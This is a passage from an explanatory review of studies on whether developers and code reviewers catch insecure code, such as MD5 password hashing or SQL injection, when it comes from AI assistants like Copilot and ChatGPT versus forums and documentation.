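One developer finished the OAuth task and asked Copilot to review the code for security. Copilot recommended several improvements, including safer storage for the tokens that give access to a user's account, but the developer ended the task without making any of them. The other developer told Copilot to act as a security expert while writing the encrypted connection. Copilot's first version accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. The developer asked for another check, and Copilot corrected the flaw.

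To see what would have happened if more people had asked about security, Mousavi and colleagues took the 38 conversations they still had and added a request to improve the code according to security best practices. In the connection task, Copilot corrected the encryption version in 13 of 14 cases and fixed the one program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing check on the server's name in 42% of cases. It did much worse on OAuth, where it never mentioned several of the weaknesses.

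The developers could therefore have removed some weaknesses without recognising them, just by asking. Related studies also suggest that asking matters. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an observational study of 15 professional engineers, found that assistants leave out security constraints unless users ask for them. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues found that telling developers to store passwords securely still worked when they used AI.

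### What people without AI used instead

In at least four of these experiments, the people without AI could search the web. Perry and colleagues gave both groups a browser. Oh and colleagues observed participants without AI searching for examples online. Jost and colleagues allowed any website that didn't include AI, and Mousavi and colleagues allowed the internet but no AI assistants. In practice, working without AI partly meant using forums and documentation. Of the 159 people in the Gemini study, 90 reported using official documentation and 84 reported using Stack Overflow.

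The experiments therefore compare AI assistants with the older sources only indirectly. In these comparisons, early Codex did worse than the web on most tasks, Gemini did at least as well as the web, and Copilot with GPT-4o did about the same on security but produced more working code.

These experiments can't compare AI with forums alone, however, because participants without AI also used documentation and wrote code from memory, and those sources differ in security. In Acar and colleagues' experiment, developers wrote more secure code with official documentation than with Stack Overflow. If the group without AI relied heavily on documentation, AI could look worse than it would against a forum alone.

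Participants with an AI assistant could usually search the web too, so the studies compare the web alone with the web plus an assistant. This would tend to shrink any difference between the sources. An assistant might still change how people search, as it did in the study by Oh and colleagues, where users of the chat tool mostly relied on it.

Comparisons of finished code also don't separate how many flaws developers were offered from what share they caught. The sharp improvement in password storage with Gemini could have occurred even if its users caught a smaller share of flaws than the people who searched the web, as long as Gemini's suggestions contained fewer flaws.

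The rigged experiments avoid this problem because the researchers knew what the tools would suggest. For the same reason, their results should stay relevant longer than those from the comparisons of finished code, since a newer model's safer suggestions wouldn't change how people react when a tool does suggest MD5. Those reactions could still change for other reasons. For example, someone who has used a reliable assistant for two years may check its code less closely than the participants did.

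### Whether AI makes people overconfident

Perry and colleagues also reported that, on every task, AI users rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without AI did, despite usually writing less secure code. One participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

Among the AI users, those who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On the folder task, people with secure answers gave it an average trust rating of 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. Distrust may have led people to check the code more carefully, or security knowledge may have produced both the distrust and the better code.

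Some of these averages are based on very few people. Only about four AI users wrote a secure answer to the folder task. For the encryption task, Perry and colleagues report that AI users who wrote insecure code rated their belief that it was secure 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for people without AI who wrote insecure code. Only two people without AI appear to have written insecure code on that task.

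The newer experiments found plenty of overconfidence, but little sign that AI caused it. After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked developers whether they believed they had solved it securely. The published percentages work out as follows:

| Developers who believed their solution was secure | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| OAuth | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
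| Both tasks | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |

None of these solutions was fully secure, so about 70% of the beliefs were wrong in both conditions.

Three of 44 people explicitly recognised that their solution was insecure when they had used Copilot, compared with eight of 44 without AI, but the researchers found no significant effect. Five of the eight came from the OAuth task, where more than half of the people without AI had failed to produce working code. Someone who hasn't solved a task will naturally deny having solved it securely, so these answers may reflect unfinished work more than an ability to spot weaknesses.

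In the Gemini study, participants' average ratings of their own code's security were 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The AI users were slightly more confident, but their code also scored slightly higher. On average, code from each group passed only about two of the five security checks.

Familiarity with a task can make developers overconfident even when they don't use AI. In the study by Oh and colleagues, participants were most confident that they understood their code on the SQL task, because many wrote SQL commands at work. The group without AI was the most confident of the three, but nine of its ten members wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection.

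This overconfidence is compatible with the distrust of AI that developers report in surveys. Only about a quarter of the people surveyed by Kudriavtseva and colleagues said they were confident in AI-generated code. On a scale from 1 to 7, users of free Gemini rated their trust in it to generate secure code at 4.20, but rated the security of the programs they had written with its help at 5.41. The questions were worded differently, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable. But people may well distrust an assistant's code in general and still trust a particular program once they have read it, run it and made a few changes. If so, their distrust offers little protection, because they believe they have already dealt with the problem.

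## One password task before and after AI assistants

The closest available comparison between code from the web and code from AI comes from repeated runs of one programming task. Naiakshina and colleagues designed the task for their 2017 study and repeated it several times before ChatGPT existed. Yardim and colleagues ran it again with students in 2023 and freelancers in 2024, when many participants took their code from an AI assistant.

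The participant takes over from a programmer who has left a team building a social network. The registration page exists, but nothing saves what new users type into it. The participant has to write code that stores each user's details, including the password, in a database. They can look anything up online. Registration works equally well whether the code hashes the password or stores it as plain text.

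### How the researchers scored the code

The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7. A program earned one point each for hashing the password, adding a salt, generating the salt randomly, using a salt of at least 32 bits, and producing a hash of at least 160 bits. It earned another point for repeating the hash enough times to slow an attacker, or half a point for a weaker setting. The last point was for using a function that also requires a lot of memory.

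| How the program stores passwords | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain text or Base64 | 0 |
| MD5 without a salt | 1 |
| SHA-256 without a salt | 2 |
| SHA-256 with a long random salt | 5 |
| bcrypt with its usual settings | 6 |
| Argon2 with a long random salt | 7 |

Base64 rewrites data in a limited set of printable characters. The result looks scrambled, but anyone can reverse it without a key.

The scale overrates salted SHA-256, which is far easier to attack than bcrypt but scores only one point less. Averages can also mislead because many programs score either 0 or 6, so it helps to count how many people hashed the passwords at all.

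### Security only on request

In the early studies, participants rarely protected passwords unless the researchers asked them to. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the first study to 40 computer science students. Of the 20 students whose instructions didn't mention secure storage, none hashed the passwords. Of the 20 told to store them securely, 12 did.

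Fifteen of the 28 students with insecure programs said they would have protected the passwords for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers to do the same job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). Four of the 22 freelancers who were given no security instruction hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 13 of the 21 who were given one. In a later questionnaire, 30 freelancers said they protected passwords without being asked, but 14 of them had first sent insecure code.

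In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the task with freelancers who knew it was research. Five of 21 wrote secure code without a security instruction, and 15 of 22 did with one. These results were similar to the earlier ones, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain why people left passwords unprotected.

A less direct prompt improved security much less. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), researchers asked half of 138 developers to write down how their password code should behave before writing it. This made the code only slightly more secure, even though the developers considered an appropriate range of threats.

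### The same request when people could use AI

Yardim and colleagues randomly divided 80 freelancers into four groups of 20. They asked one group to use any AI assistant, another to store the passwords securely, and a third to do both. The fourth group received no extra instruction. People in every group could choose to use AI.

| Instruction | Used AI | Mean score of first submissions | Hashed the passwords | Mean score in 2019 study | Hashed the passwords in 2019 study |
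|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 20 | 1.3 | 4 of 20 | 0.8 | 4 of 22 |
| Use AI | 15 of 20 | 0.3 | 2 of 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Be secure | 11 of 20 | 4.0 | 16 of 20 | 2.2 | 13 of 21 |
| Both | 13 of 20 | 3.3 | 14 of 20 | not tested | not tested |

The 2019 averages come from the individual scores printed in that paper. Scores rose between the two studies, both with and without a security instruction.

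Both groups given a security instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without one. Asking freelancers to use AI made no significant difference, with or without a security instruction. About one in five freelancers given no security instruction hashed the passwords in 2019, and almost the same share did in 2024. These results are good evidence that developers look for security problems when the task calls for it, wherever they get their code.

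Yardim and colleagues suggest that AI assistance contributed to the rise in scores since 2019, but people who didn't use AI also improved. In the group with only a security instruction, AI users averaged 4.2 and the others 3.7, both well above the 2019 average of 2.2. In the group with no instruction, AI users scored slightly lower than the others, at 1.0 against 1.4. Most of the rise in first scores must therefore have another cause, such as better tutorials or a different mix of freelancers.

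The apparent benefit from AI was much larger in the group with both instructions, where the 13 AI users averaged 4.6 and the seven who didn't use AI averaged 0.9, a statistically significant difference. But those seven had disregarded the request to use AI, and six of them also failed to hash the passwords. They may have paid less attention to the instructions, although three of the six believed their first submission was secure. The comparison within the security-only group is more informative because nobody there was given an instruction about AI.

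Across the two groups, six of the 24 AI users given a security instruction still submitted an unsalted fast hash. One used MD5 and five used SHA-256. The researchers didn't record what the assistants suggested to the freelancers, so we can't tell how many of the six accepted a bad suggestion and how many rejected a better one.

### What happened after a second request

In the 2019 study, when freelancers hadn't protected the passwords, the supposed employer pointed out that the password was readable in the database and asked, "Could you also store it securely?" One freelancer replied that it was "a piece of cake" and ten minutes later added MD5 hashing without a salt. Another asked for €20 more.

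Yardim and colleagues sent a similar request to 41 of their 80 freelancers, and 35 submitted new code. The other six left their passwords in Base64. Most of the six thought the passwords were already encrypted or that Base64 was secure.

The request helps separate two reasons for insecure code. Someone who knew how to store passwords securely but hadn't thought to do so could now do it, while someone who didn't know how would probably still get it wrong. The table below, counted from the individual results in the two papers, shows how people who received the request stored passwords.

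| Final method after the request | 2019 study | 2024, no AI | 2024, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| bcrypt or PBKDF2 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Fast hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Base64 or reversible encryption | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 19 |

In 2024, about three-quarters of the AI users ended up with a suitable scheme, compared with two-fifths of those who didn't use AI and just over a fifth of participants in the 2019 study. The groups are small and people chose whether to use AI, so the AI users' advantage may be smaller than it looks. The 2019 researchers also accepted anything that looked hashed, so they didn't send the request to people who had used Base64 from the start. The 2024 study included such people, which makes its results look somewhat worse by comparison.

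The most likely explanation is that assistants often recommend bcrypt to anyone who asks how to store passwords securely. Researchers in the 2019 study could trace 16 people's security code to online examples, six of which used MD5. If AI mainly replaced bad examples with good ones, developers were given insecure code less often but didn't get any better at catching it.

The request also worked surprisingly well for people who had started with no security instruction. They then averaged 5.2, compared with 4.6 for the group told from the start to write secure code. People may find it easier to add security once the program works, or the difference may be chance. Either way, much of the insecure code came from people who could write more secure code when asked.

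### What the students' screens showed

Yardim and colleagues also recorded the screens of 21 computer science students, who had the same four sets of instructions. Only eight produced a working program. All seven who hashed the passwords in their final code had copied the security code, five from an AI assistant, one from a blog and one from Stack Overflow.

Two students made the same mistake of copying unsalted SHA-256, one from a Stack Overflow thread that didn't discuss salting and the other from ChatGPT. Both scored 2. The Stack Overflow user had named a function "getPasswordHash" before looking anything up, so they knew that passwords needed hashing but apparently not that they needed a salt.

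They reached this result in different ways. ChatGPT first recommended bcrypt with a salt and gave the student secure code. The student couldn't get the bcrypt library to work, told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible, and asked how else to hash a password. ChatGPT then supplied the weaker code. A study of only the finished programs would count one missed weakness for each source, and would not show that the ChatGPT user had rejected a secure answer because it was inconvenient.

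A third student also asked ChatGPT to avoid external libraries but asked specifically about a random salt, got salted SHA-256, and scored 5. ChatGPT's answer depended partly on whether the student already knew what to ask for.

Another student, whose only instruction was to use AI, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and got several suggestions for making the program work, including bcrypt. The student adopted all of them except bcrypt, and later told the interviewer that they hadn't known security was needed. A student given both instructions also ignored unprompted advice to hash and salt passwords while struggling to make the program work. These cases show that people focused on getting code to work can pass over a secure suggestion from an assistant, much as they pass over a warning under a forum answer.

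Copying could also protect students who didn't understand the code. One had never heard of salting but pasted in ChatGPT's bcrypt code, which adds a salt automatically, and scored 6. Another received PBKDF2 code and made it less secure by changing it, ending up with only 1,000 repetitions and losing half a point.

The only student to score 7 had no security instruction. This student searched for hashing and salting, found Argon2 mentioned in several places, and read OWASP's advice, which recommended Argon2 but gave no code. After looking at a Stack Overflow thread, the student asked Microsoft Copilot for an example and pasted it in. The forum, OWASP's advice and the assistant each helped, so crediting any one of them with the score would be misleading.

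Few students checked AI code carefully. Eleven of the 21 said checking an assistant's answers was important, and 14 said they didn't trust its security suggestions. The recordings show 17 students using AI, but only two of them checked each snippet before using it, so distrust expressed in an interview was again a poor guide to what people did. One of those two never produced a working program, and the other submitted the salted SHA-256 rather than bcrypt.

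### Why copying seemed to improve security

In their 2018 study, Naiakshina and colleagues found that copying code was associated with better security. Of the 40 students, 17 copied code for storing passwords, and 12 of those hashed the passwords, while none of the other 23 did. Yet Acar and colleagues had found that developers restricted to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those with official documentation or books, and Fischer and colleagues had traced insecure snippets into many thousands of apps.

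These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Acar and colleagues compared one source with another. The password study compared students who copied security code with students who didn't, most of whom had stored passwords as plain text. Fourteen of the 17 who copied had been given a security instruction, and 14 of the 20 students given that instruction tried to protect the passwords. So copying was largely a sign that a student had tried to protect them, and the result doesn't show that the same students would have done worse writing their own code.

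The students also found better examples than many forum users had. Nine of the 12 who hashed the passwords scored 6, and the pages they copied from generally offered only strong methods. Seven of the 12 used Spring, a web framework with its own password-hashing tool, and all seven scored 6. The other five, who had to assemble the protection themselves, scored from 2 to 6.

Some students avoided bad code when a page offered something better. One tutorial began with MD5, warned that it was open to attack, and then showed stronger methods. The student who used this tutorial skipped MD5 and chose PBKDF2, though with an outdated number of iterations. Naiakshina and colleagues report that no student copied the least secure example on a page. This is one of the few signs that web users caught insecure code, but the pages also showed them alternatives and often warnings, and nearly all of the students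 had been told to write secure code.

Another student combined code from four websites and left out the salt, even though one example from Stack Overflow had a place for it.

### How fair the comparison is

The earlier and later freelancer studies differ in how they recruited participants, as well as in whether AI assistants had arrived. The 2019 researchers approached people on Freelancer.com with what looked like a real job. Yardim and colleagues openly advertised a study on Upwork and chose participants from 1,455 applicants. Results from Danilova and colleagues suggest that disguising the study mattered little, but the website and the selection of applicants could still have mattered. The two samples had similar average Java experience, between six and seven years.

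The years between the studies are harder to allow for, because web tutorials, password libraries and common knowledge all had time to improve. Ten of the 43 freelancers in 2019 had MD5 in their final code, compared with three of the 80 in 2024, one of whom hadn't used AI. Crediting AI assistants with the whole change would therefore overstate their effect.

The freelancer study also randomized only the instructions, so people partly chose whether to use AI. Twelve of the 40 freelancers asked to use it didn't, while 18 of the 40 who weren't asked did. Of the 34 who didn't use AI, 18 said they would have if it hadn't been a study. The freelancers reported their own use, which may not be accurate. In the student study, one person denied using AI during the task, but the recording showed Microsoft Copilot.

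Password storage is a favourable task for AI because it has a well-known answer that fits in a few lines. It was also the task where assistants helped most in the Gemini experiment by Jost and colleagues. AI users could therefore score well without catching any insecure code. On tasks where assistants often supply insecure code, the same habit of pasting without checking could lead to much worse results. The students' behaviour is therefore more likely to carry over to other tasks than the freelancers' scores are.

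### No test of the same code from both sources

Yardim and colleagues review earlier research on password storage and AI assistants. None of the studies they describe showed developers the same flawed code as a forum answer and as an AI assistant's answer. The large experiments by Acar, Perry, Jost, Mousavi and their colleagues did not do this either, because the code changed along with the source.

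The password studies don't show whether developers catch insecure code better when it comes from an assistant or a forum. In 2019, people often found MD5 on the web, while in 2024 they often got bcrypt from an assistant. The closest match is only two students who pasted in unsalted SHA-256, and one of them had already seen a better answer. We can't tell from the recordings or scores whether the ChatGPT user would have been more suspicious of the same lines on Stack Overflow.

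## Whether a second person catches it in code review

When students in the password study pasted in unsalted SHA-256, nobody else read their code before the researchers scored it. On many software teams, a colleague would have reviewed it first. Unlike the author, a reviewer isn't struggling to make the code run, and she has no reason to defend a snippet she didn't choose. But a pull request usually shows her the code without the forum thread or chat behind it, so she won't learn that ChatGPT recommended bcrypt first.

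A reviewer's reading matters more when the developer who submitted the code has read it carelessly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The true share of thorough readers may be even lower, because people tend to exaggerate their own care in surveys. A careful reviewer may therefore be the first person to read much AI-generated code closely.

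### Reviewers looking for planted flaws

Most of what researchers know about security in code review comes from studies of human-written code. In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done well partly by flagging more code.

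Edmundson's reviewers knew they were looking for security problems. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested an ordinary review, in which nobody mentions security. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Each person saw one of two versions. One pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command, which left the program open to SQL injection. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one.

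Of the 80 people who had the first version, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection. Only 14 of the 66 who had the second (21%) found the unchecked number. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters, and they have much the same remedy. The researchers think SQL injection was easier to find because it is a textbook attack with a familiar pattern, and many participants said it was common and easy to notice.

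The result for SQL injection is encouraging. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which only about half of the participants found, so the reviewers weren't neglecting security in favour of function. They also did much better than the participants in the experiment by Oh and colleagues, where most of the professionals submitted code open to SQL injection. The people and tasks were different, but SQL injection may be easier to spot in someone else's code.

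Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another seven found the unchecked number. The other 60 never found the flaw in their version.

### Asking reviewers to look for security

A team doesn't know in advance which changes contain flaws, but it can ask reviewers to look for security problems in general. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this helps. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users of a web service. The program hashed passwords with MD5. It also had a less obvious flaw. When a database command failed, the program copied the whole command, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, into an error log.

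One group had no special instructions. The researchers told a second group that they were interested in security and explained what a vulnerability is. Two more groups had the same instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions based on OWASP's review guide, and the other's had seven chosen to fit this particular code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found MD5 | Found the password in the log |
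|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

The paper prints 61% for the last group's MD5 result, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

A sentence or two of instructions to focus on security tripled the share of reviewers who found at least one vulnerability, from 24% (8 of 33) to 72% (84 of 117). According to the paper's abstract, the instructions make reviewers eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which rose from 0.32 (8 to 25) to 2.55 (84 to 33).

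The checklists added no significant benefit, even when every question fitted the code. A checklist could remind reviewers to check the hash function, but they also had to know that MD5 was a poor one. One reviewer with a checklist noticed the MD5 and judged it a good choice. Another searched Google to find out how strong it was. A few reviewers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

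The catch rates in both experiments may be somewhat high because the participants were volunteers who stayed to the end. In the second experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the study left before finishing. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates, although people who received a long checklist may have been more likely to give up.

### Lack of attention and lack of knowledge

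A reviewer can miss a flaw because she isn't thinking about security, and asking for a security review should easily fix that. She can also miss it because she doesn't know that the code is dangerous, in which case she needs training, or the team needs a specialist or a tool that can recognise the flaw.

The two experiments by Braz and her colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much each matters. For the 2021 flaws, the middle column below counts everyone who found the flaw by the end of the second look. For the 2022 flaws, it combines the three groups that were looking for security problems.

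| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt | Missed despite the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81% | 19% |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 21% | 32% | 68% |
| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 21% | 62% | 38% |
| Password in the log (2022) | 3% | 46% | 54% |

If the prompt made every reviewer check for security, the middle column would show the share who could recognise the flaw. Dividing the first column by the middle one would then give the share of those reviewers who noticed it unprompted. That share would be about 80% for SQL injection, 67% for the unchecked number, 34% for MD5 and 7% for the password in the log.

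How much attention and knowledge mattered therefore varied greatly by flaw. Most people who could recognise SQL injection did so without a prompt, perhaps because seeing a database command reminded them of the attack. A line that writes to a log looks routine, and almost everyone who could have seen the danger missed it until the researchers mentioned security. The one reviewer who caught it unprompted worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. The main obstacle with the unchecked number was recognising the flaw, since two-thirds of reviewers missed it even when they knew a vulnerability was there.

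Reviewers' explanations of their own mistakes broadly agree with this. Those with no instructions most often said that they missed MD5 because they lacked knowledge or experience, and that they missed the password in the log because they were focusing on something other than security. Three people said they overlooked MD5 because finding such things wasn't their responsibility. One assumed that there would be a separate security assessment.

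The division is less clean than the arithmetic suggests, because reviewers may not read closely even when prompted. Of those who never found the unchecked number, ten blamed a lack of attention, nine had concentrated on other aspects of the code, and only six mentioned a lack of knowledge. Eight had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. But attention depends partly on knowledge, since a reviewer who has seen this kind of flaw before knows which lines to read twice. Confidence also mattered for a few people in the 2021 experiment, who had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't sure enough to report it until they heard that a vulnerability existed.

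Security instructions affect reviewers much as they affect the people who write the code. In the 2019 password study, a security instruction raised the share of freelancers who hashed passwords from 18% to 62%. Among reviewers, 21% noticed MD5 without such an instruction and 62% noticed it with one. The match is partly a coincidence, because freelancers who used MD5 were counted as having hashed the passwords. Even so, it suggests that a reviewer is not a fully independent check. If nobody on a team has asked for secure code, the writer and the reviewer are both likely to overlook the same flaw.

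Adding reviewers would help less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If 100 changes use MD5, reviewers looking for security problems would let about 38 through at the rate above. A second set of reviewers with the same catch rate would reduce that to about 14, but only if they missed flaws independently of the first set. Colleagues who trained together or learned from the same codebase will often have the same gaps in their knowledge.

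### Flaws that passed review in Chromium OS

Experiments with planted flaws can't show what happens when reviewers know a project well and have a stake in it. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that let one through, using records from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system led by Google. The project requires a review of every change.

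To find the successful reviews, they searched the comments on about 405,000 review requests from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related words. They read the promising matches and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a flaw and the author had agreed. To find the failed reviews, they traced 239 security flaws that the project had later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. This gave them 374 reviews in which someone had approved insecure code.

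It would be wrong to add these numbers together and conclude that reviewers caught 58% of flaws. Paul and colleagues collected the two sets separately, and each is incomplete in its own way. The search missed any reviewer who described a flaw in other words, and the list of failures leaves out every flaw that nobody has discovered. Comparing types of flaw is more informative:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
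|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation, such as a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor control of access | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers were best at catching flaws they could see in a few lines, such as a call to strcpy, and worst at catching those that required them to understand more of the program or imagine what a user might enter. This fits the 2021 experiment, where people recognised the familiar pattern of SQL injection but missed the unchecked number.

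The contrast is probably exaggerated. The search words included "strcpy" and "race", which suited the search to finding comments about dangerous functions and badly coordinated tasks. When reviewers miss a dangerous function, people may later classify the flaw by its consequence, such as an overflow, which would help explain why the table shows no misses. Some flaws are also easier than others for outsiders to discover after release. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 53 to 0 and 9 to 72, but they make the exact proportions unreliable.

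The researchers also found that reviewers were less likely to catch a flaw when the change touched more directories, which was the strongest predictor in the analysis, or when it affected a file that people had already changed many times. They were more likely to catch one when the change was a bug fix, when the review took longer, and when the reviewer and author had often reviewed each other's work.

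People with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a flaw. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that experience makes reviewers worse. Experienced people may receive the most difficult changes, or have so many reviews that they spend less time on each. But Edmundson, Acar, Jost and their colleagues also found that general experience gave little protection. In the 2021 experiment, reviewers did better if they habitually considered vulnerabilities when writing code and if they reviewed code often. Having taken a security course made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for other factors.

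Many of the weaknesses that AI models introduce are kinds that reviewers find hard to catch. In the file-import feature from Wu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, a reviewer would have had to notice an unsafe default setting that doesn't appear in the code, which is harder than noticing MD5, which appears by name.

### How reviewers say they treat AI code

Reviewers report being stricter with AI code than with human code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. When some doubt remained at the end of a review, 19% would block a human's change and 44% would block an AI's.

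They also said they looked for different evidence when reviewing AI-written changes than human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases enough to approve, compared with 29% for human-written changes, and they relied less on test coverage. They also put more emphasis on keeping the change small and were twice as likely to pause a review because nobody clearly owned the code.

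If reviewers behave this way, they should catch more flaws in AI code. Reasoning through critical cases could reveal an unchecked number that ordinary tests would miss. But the survey records only what people say they do, and most students in the password study said they distrusted AI code but did little to check it. The questionnaire also put human and AI code side by side, which may have encouraged people to describe a bigger difference than they would show in practice. Review records from real projects show that people exchange more rounds of comments over AI code, but also that many agents' pull requests receive no human review.

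### Telling people that AI wrote the code

Some experiments label code with its supposed source to test whether knowing the source changes what people do. The earliest, from 2020, predates modern AI assistants. Rahman and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests that appeared to come from a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted slightly fewer from the machine. They may have caught more mistakes, but they may also have turned down more good code.

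Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, measured whether people fixed mistakes. They gave 28 participants, most of them students, three Java programs containing code from GitHub Copilot. They had chosen prompts that led Copilot to introduce 12 bugs of different kinds. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, Copilot gave lions feathers. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the others nothing about its origin. An eye tracker recorded where everyone looked.

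The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs, or about seven of the 12 per person, and the uninformed group repaired 44.6%, or a little over five. The informed group did better on eight bugs, the same on three and worse on one. Its members also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a higher mental workload. They may have divided their time differently between the code and the comments, but the difference in the eye-tracking data could easily be due to chance.

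In the uninformed group, 11 of the 14 people said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written the code. So a team that doesn't label AI code can't count on its reviewers to recognise it and take extra care.

The informed group may have done better because knowing about Copilot made them more suspicious, as the optimists predict. Some of the improvement may also have come from the tool itself, since everyone could use Copilot to make repairs and the informed group used it more. Each group had 14 people and the p-value was 0.042, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on its size.

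A much larger experiment found no such benefit. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and whether the code was simple or complex. They measured how often participants accepted wrong revisions and rejected correct ones, to distinguish better judgement from a general reluctance to accept revisions.

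The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, whether the code was simple or complex. People did accept wrong revisions more often when the code was complex.

The study is large for this field, but it doesn't prove that labels make no difference. If half of the participants saw a wrong revision, fewer than a hundred people per label would have had the chance to catch one. A difference of ten percentage points in the catch rate could easily go undetected in groups of that size.

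The third recent experiment used security code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities. For each one, participants chose between two patches (code changes meant to fix it), one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both patches passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the patches, and let them choose again.

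Some participants switched to the patch labeled as human-written, and a few said they did so because of its supposed author. Those who mentioned the source in their explanations were more likely to switch, but most participants ignored it. They cared more about whether a patch seemed correct, made clear how it fixed the vulnerability and kept the program working as before.

This is good evidence that some people prefer code by humans, but weak evidence about how often they catch insecure code. Participants had to pick one patch even if they thought both were good or both were bad. They also had a description of the vulnerability, which reviewers usually don't have. Revealing a source and immediately offering a second choice may have suggested that the source should matter. Since both labels were attached to AI-written code, switching didn't get participants human-written code, and could have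 made the result more or less secure.

### Why the label experiments disagree

The experiments asked people to do different things, so their results are easier to reconcile than they first appear:

| Experiment | Participants | What differed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Human or machine label | Acceptance of pull requests |
| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | Told about Copilot or told nothing | Repair of ordinary bugs |
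| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Human or AI label | Acceptance of correct and wrong revisions |
| Iannone and colleagues | 111 students, 14 professionals | Human and AI labels revealed after a first choice | Preference between two security patches |

People who repair code have more opportunity to use information about its source. Tang's participants had 20 minutes for each program, knew that their job was to find and fix mistakes, and could run the code. Several said that Copilot's mistakes differed from people's, with sound syntax but poor logic, so knowing the source could help them decide where to look. Someone who has to accept or reject a single revision has less to gain from knowing its source, because the revision is already in front of her.

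When a reviewer must choose between two patches that both look adequate, even a slight preference for human code can determine which one she picks. The same preference might never lead her to reject a single patch that she would otherwise approve. Developers can therefore distrust AI code, as Iannone's participants and Rahman's respondents seem to, without that distrust improving the decisions that Singh and colleagues measured.

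The comparison groups also differed. Tang's uninformed participants saw no label, and most of them didn't think about the source at all, while Singh's participants always saw a label. Any mention of a source, human or AI, might make people read more carefully, in which case a study that compares two labels would find no difference. None of these experiments included a condition that could test this. Experience may matter too, since a hint about likely mistakes may help students more than developers who review code every day.

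None of the four studies measured how often reviewers catch insecure code. Only Iannone and colleagues studied security in particular, and they recorded preferences. Edmundson and colleagues and Braz and colleagues did measure whether reviewers find security flaws, but neither group told reviewers that an AI had written the code.

An AI label may help less with security flaws than with ordinary bugs. A careful reader would notice code that gives a lion feathers, and running a broken calculator reveals the fault. Someone who responds to the label by testing more thoroughly would find many such bugs, but MD5 would pass every test. A label can also make a reviewer more careful without making her think about security. Even when reviewers were explicitly asked to look for security problems, 38% missed the MD5 and more than half missed the password in the log. A label that doesn't mention security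 would probably be less effective than that request.

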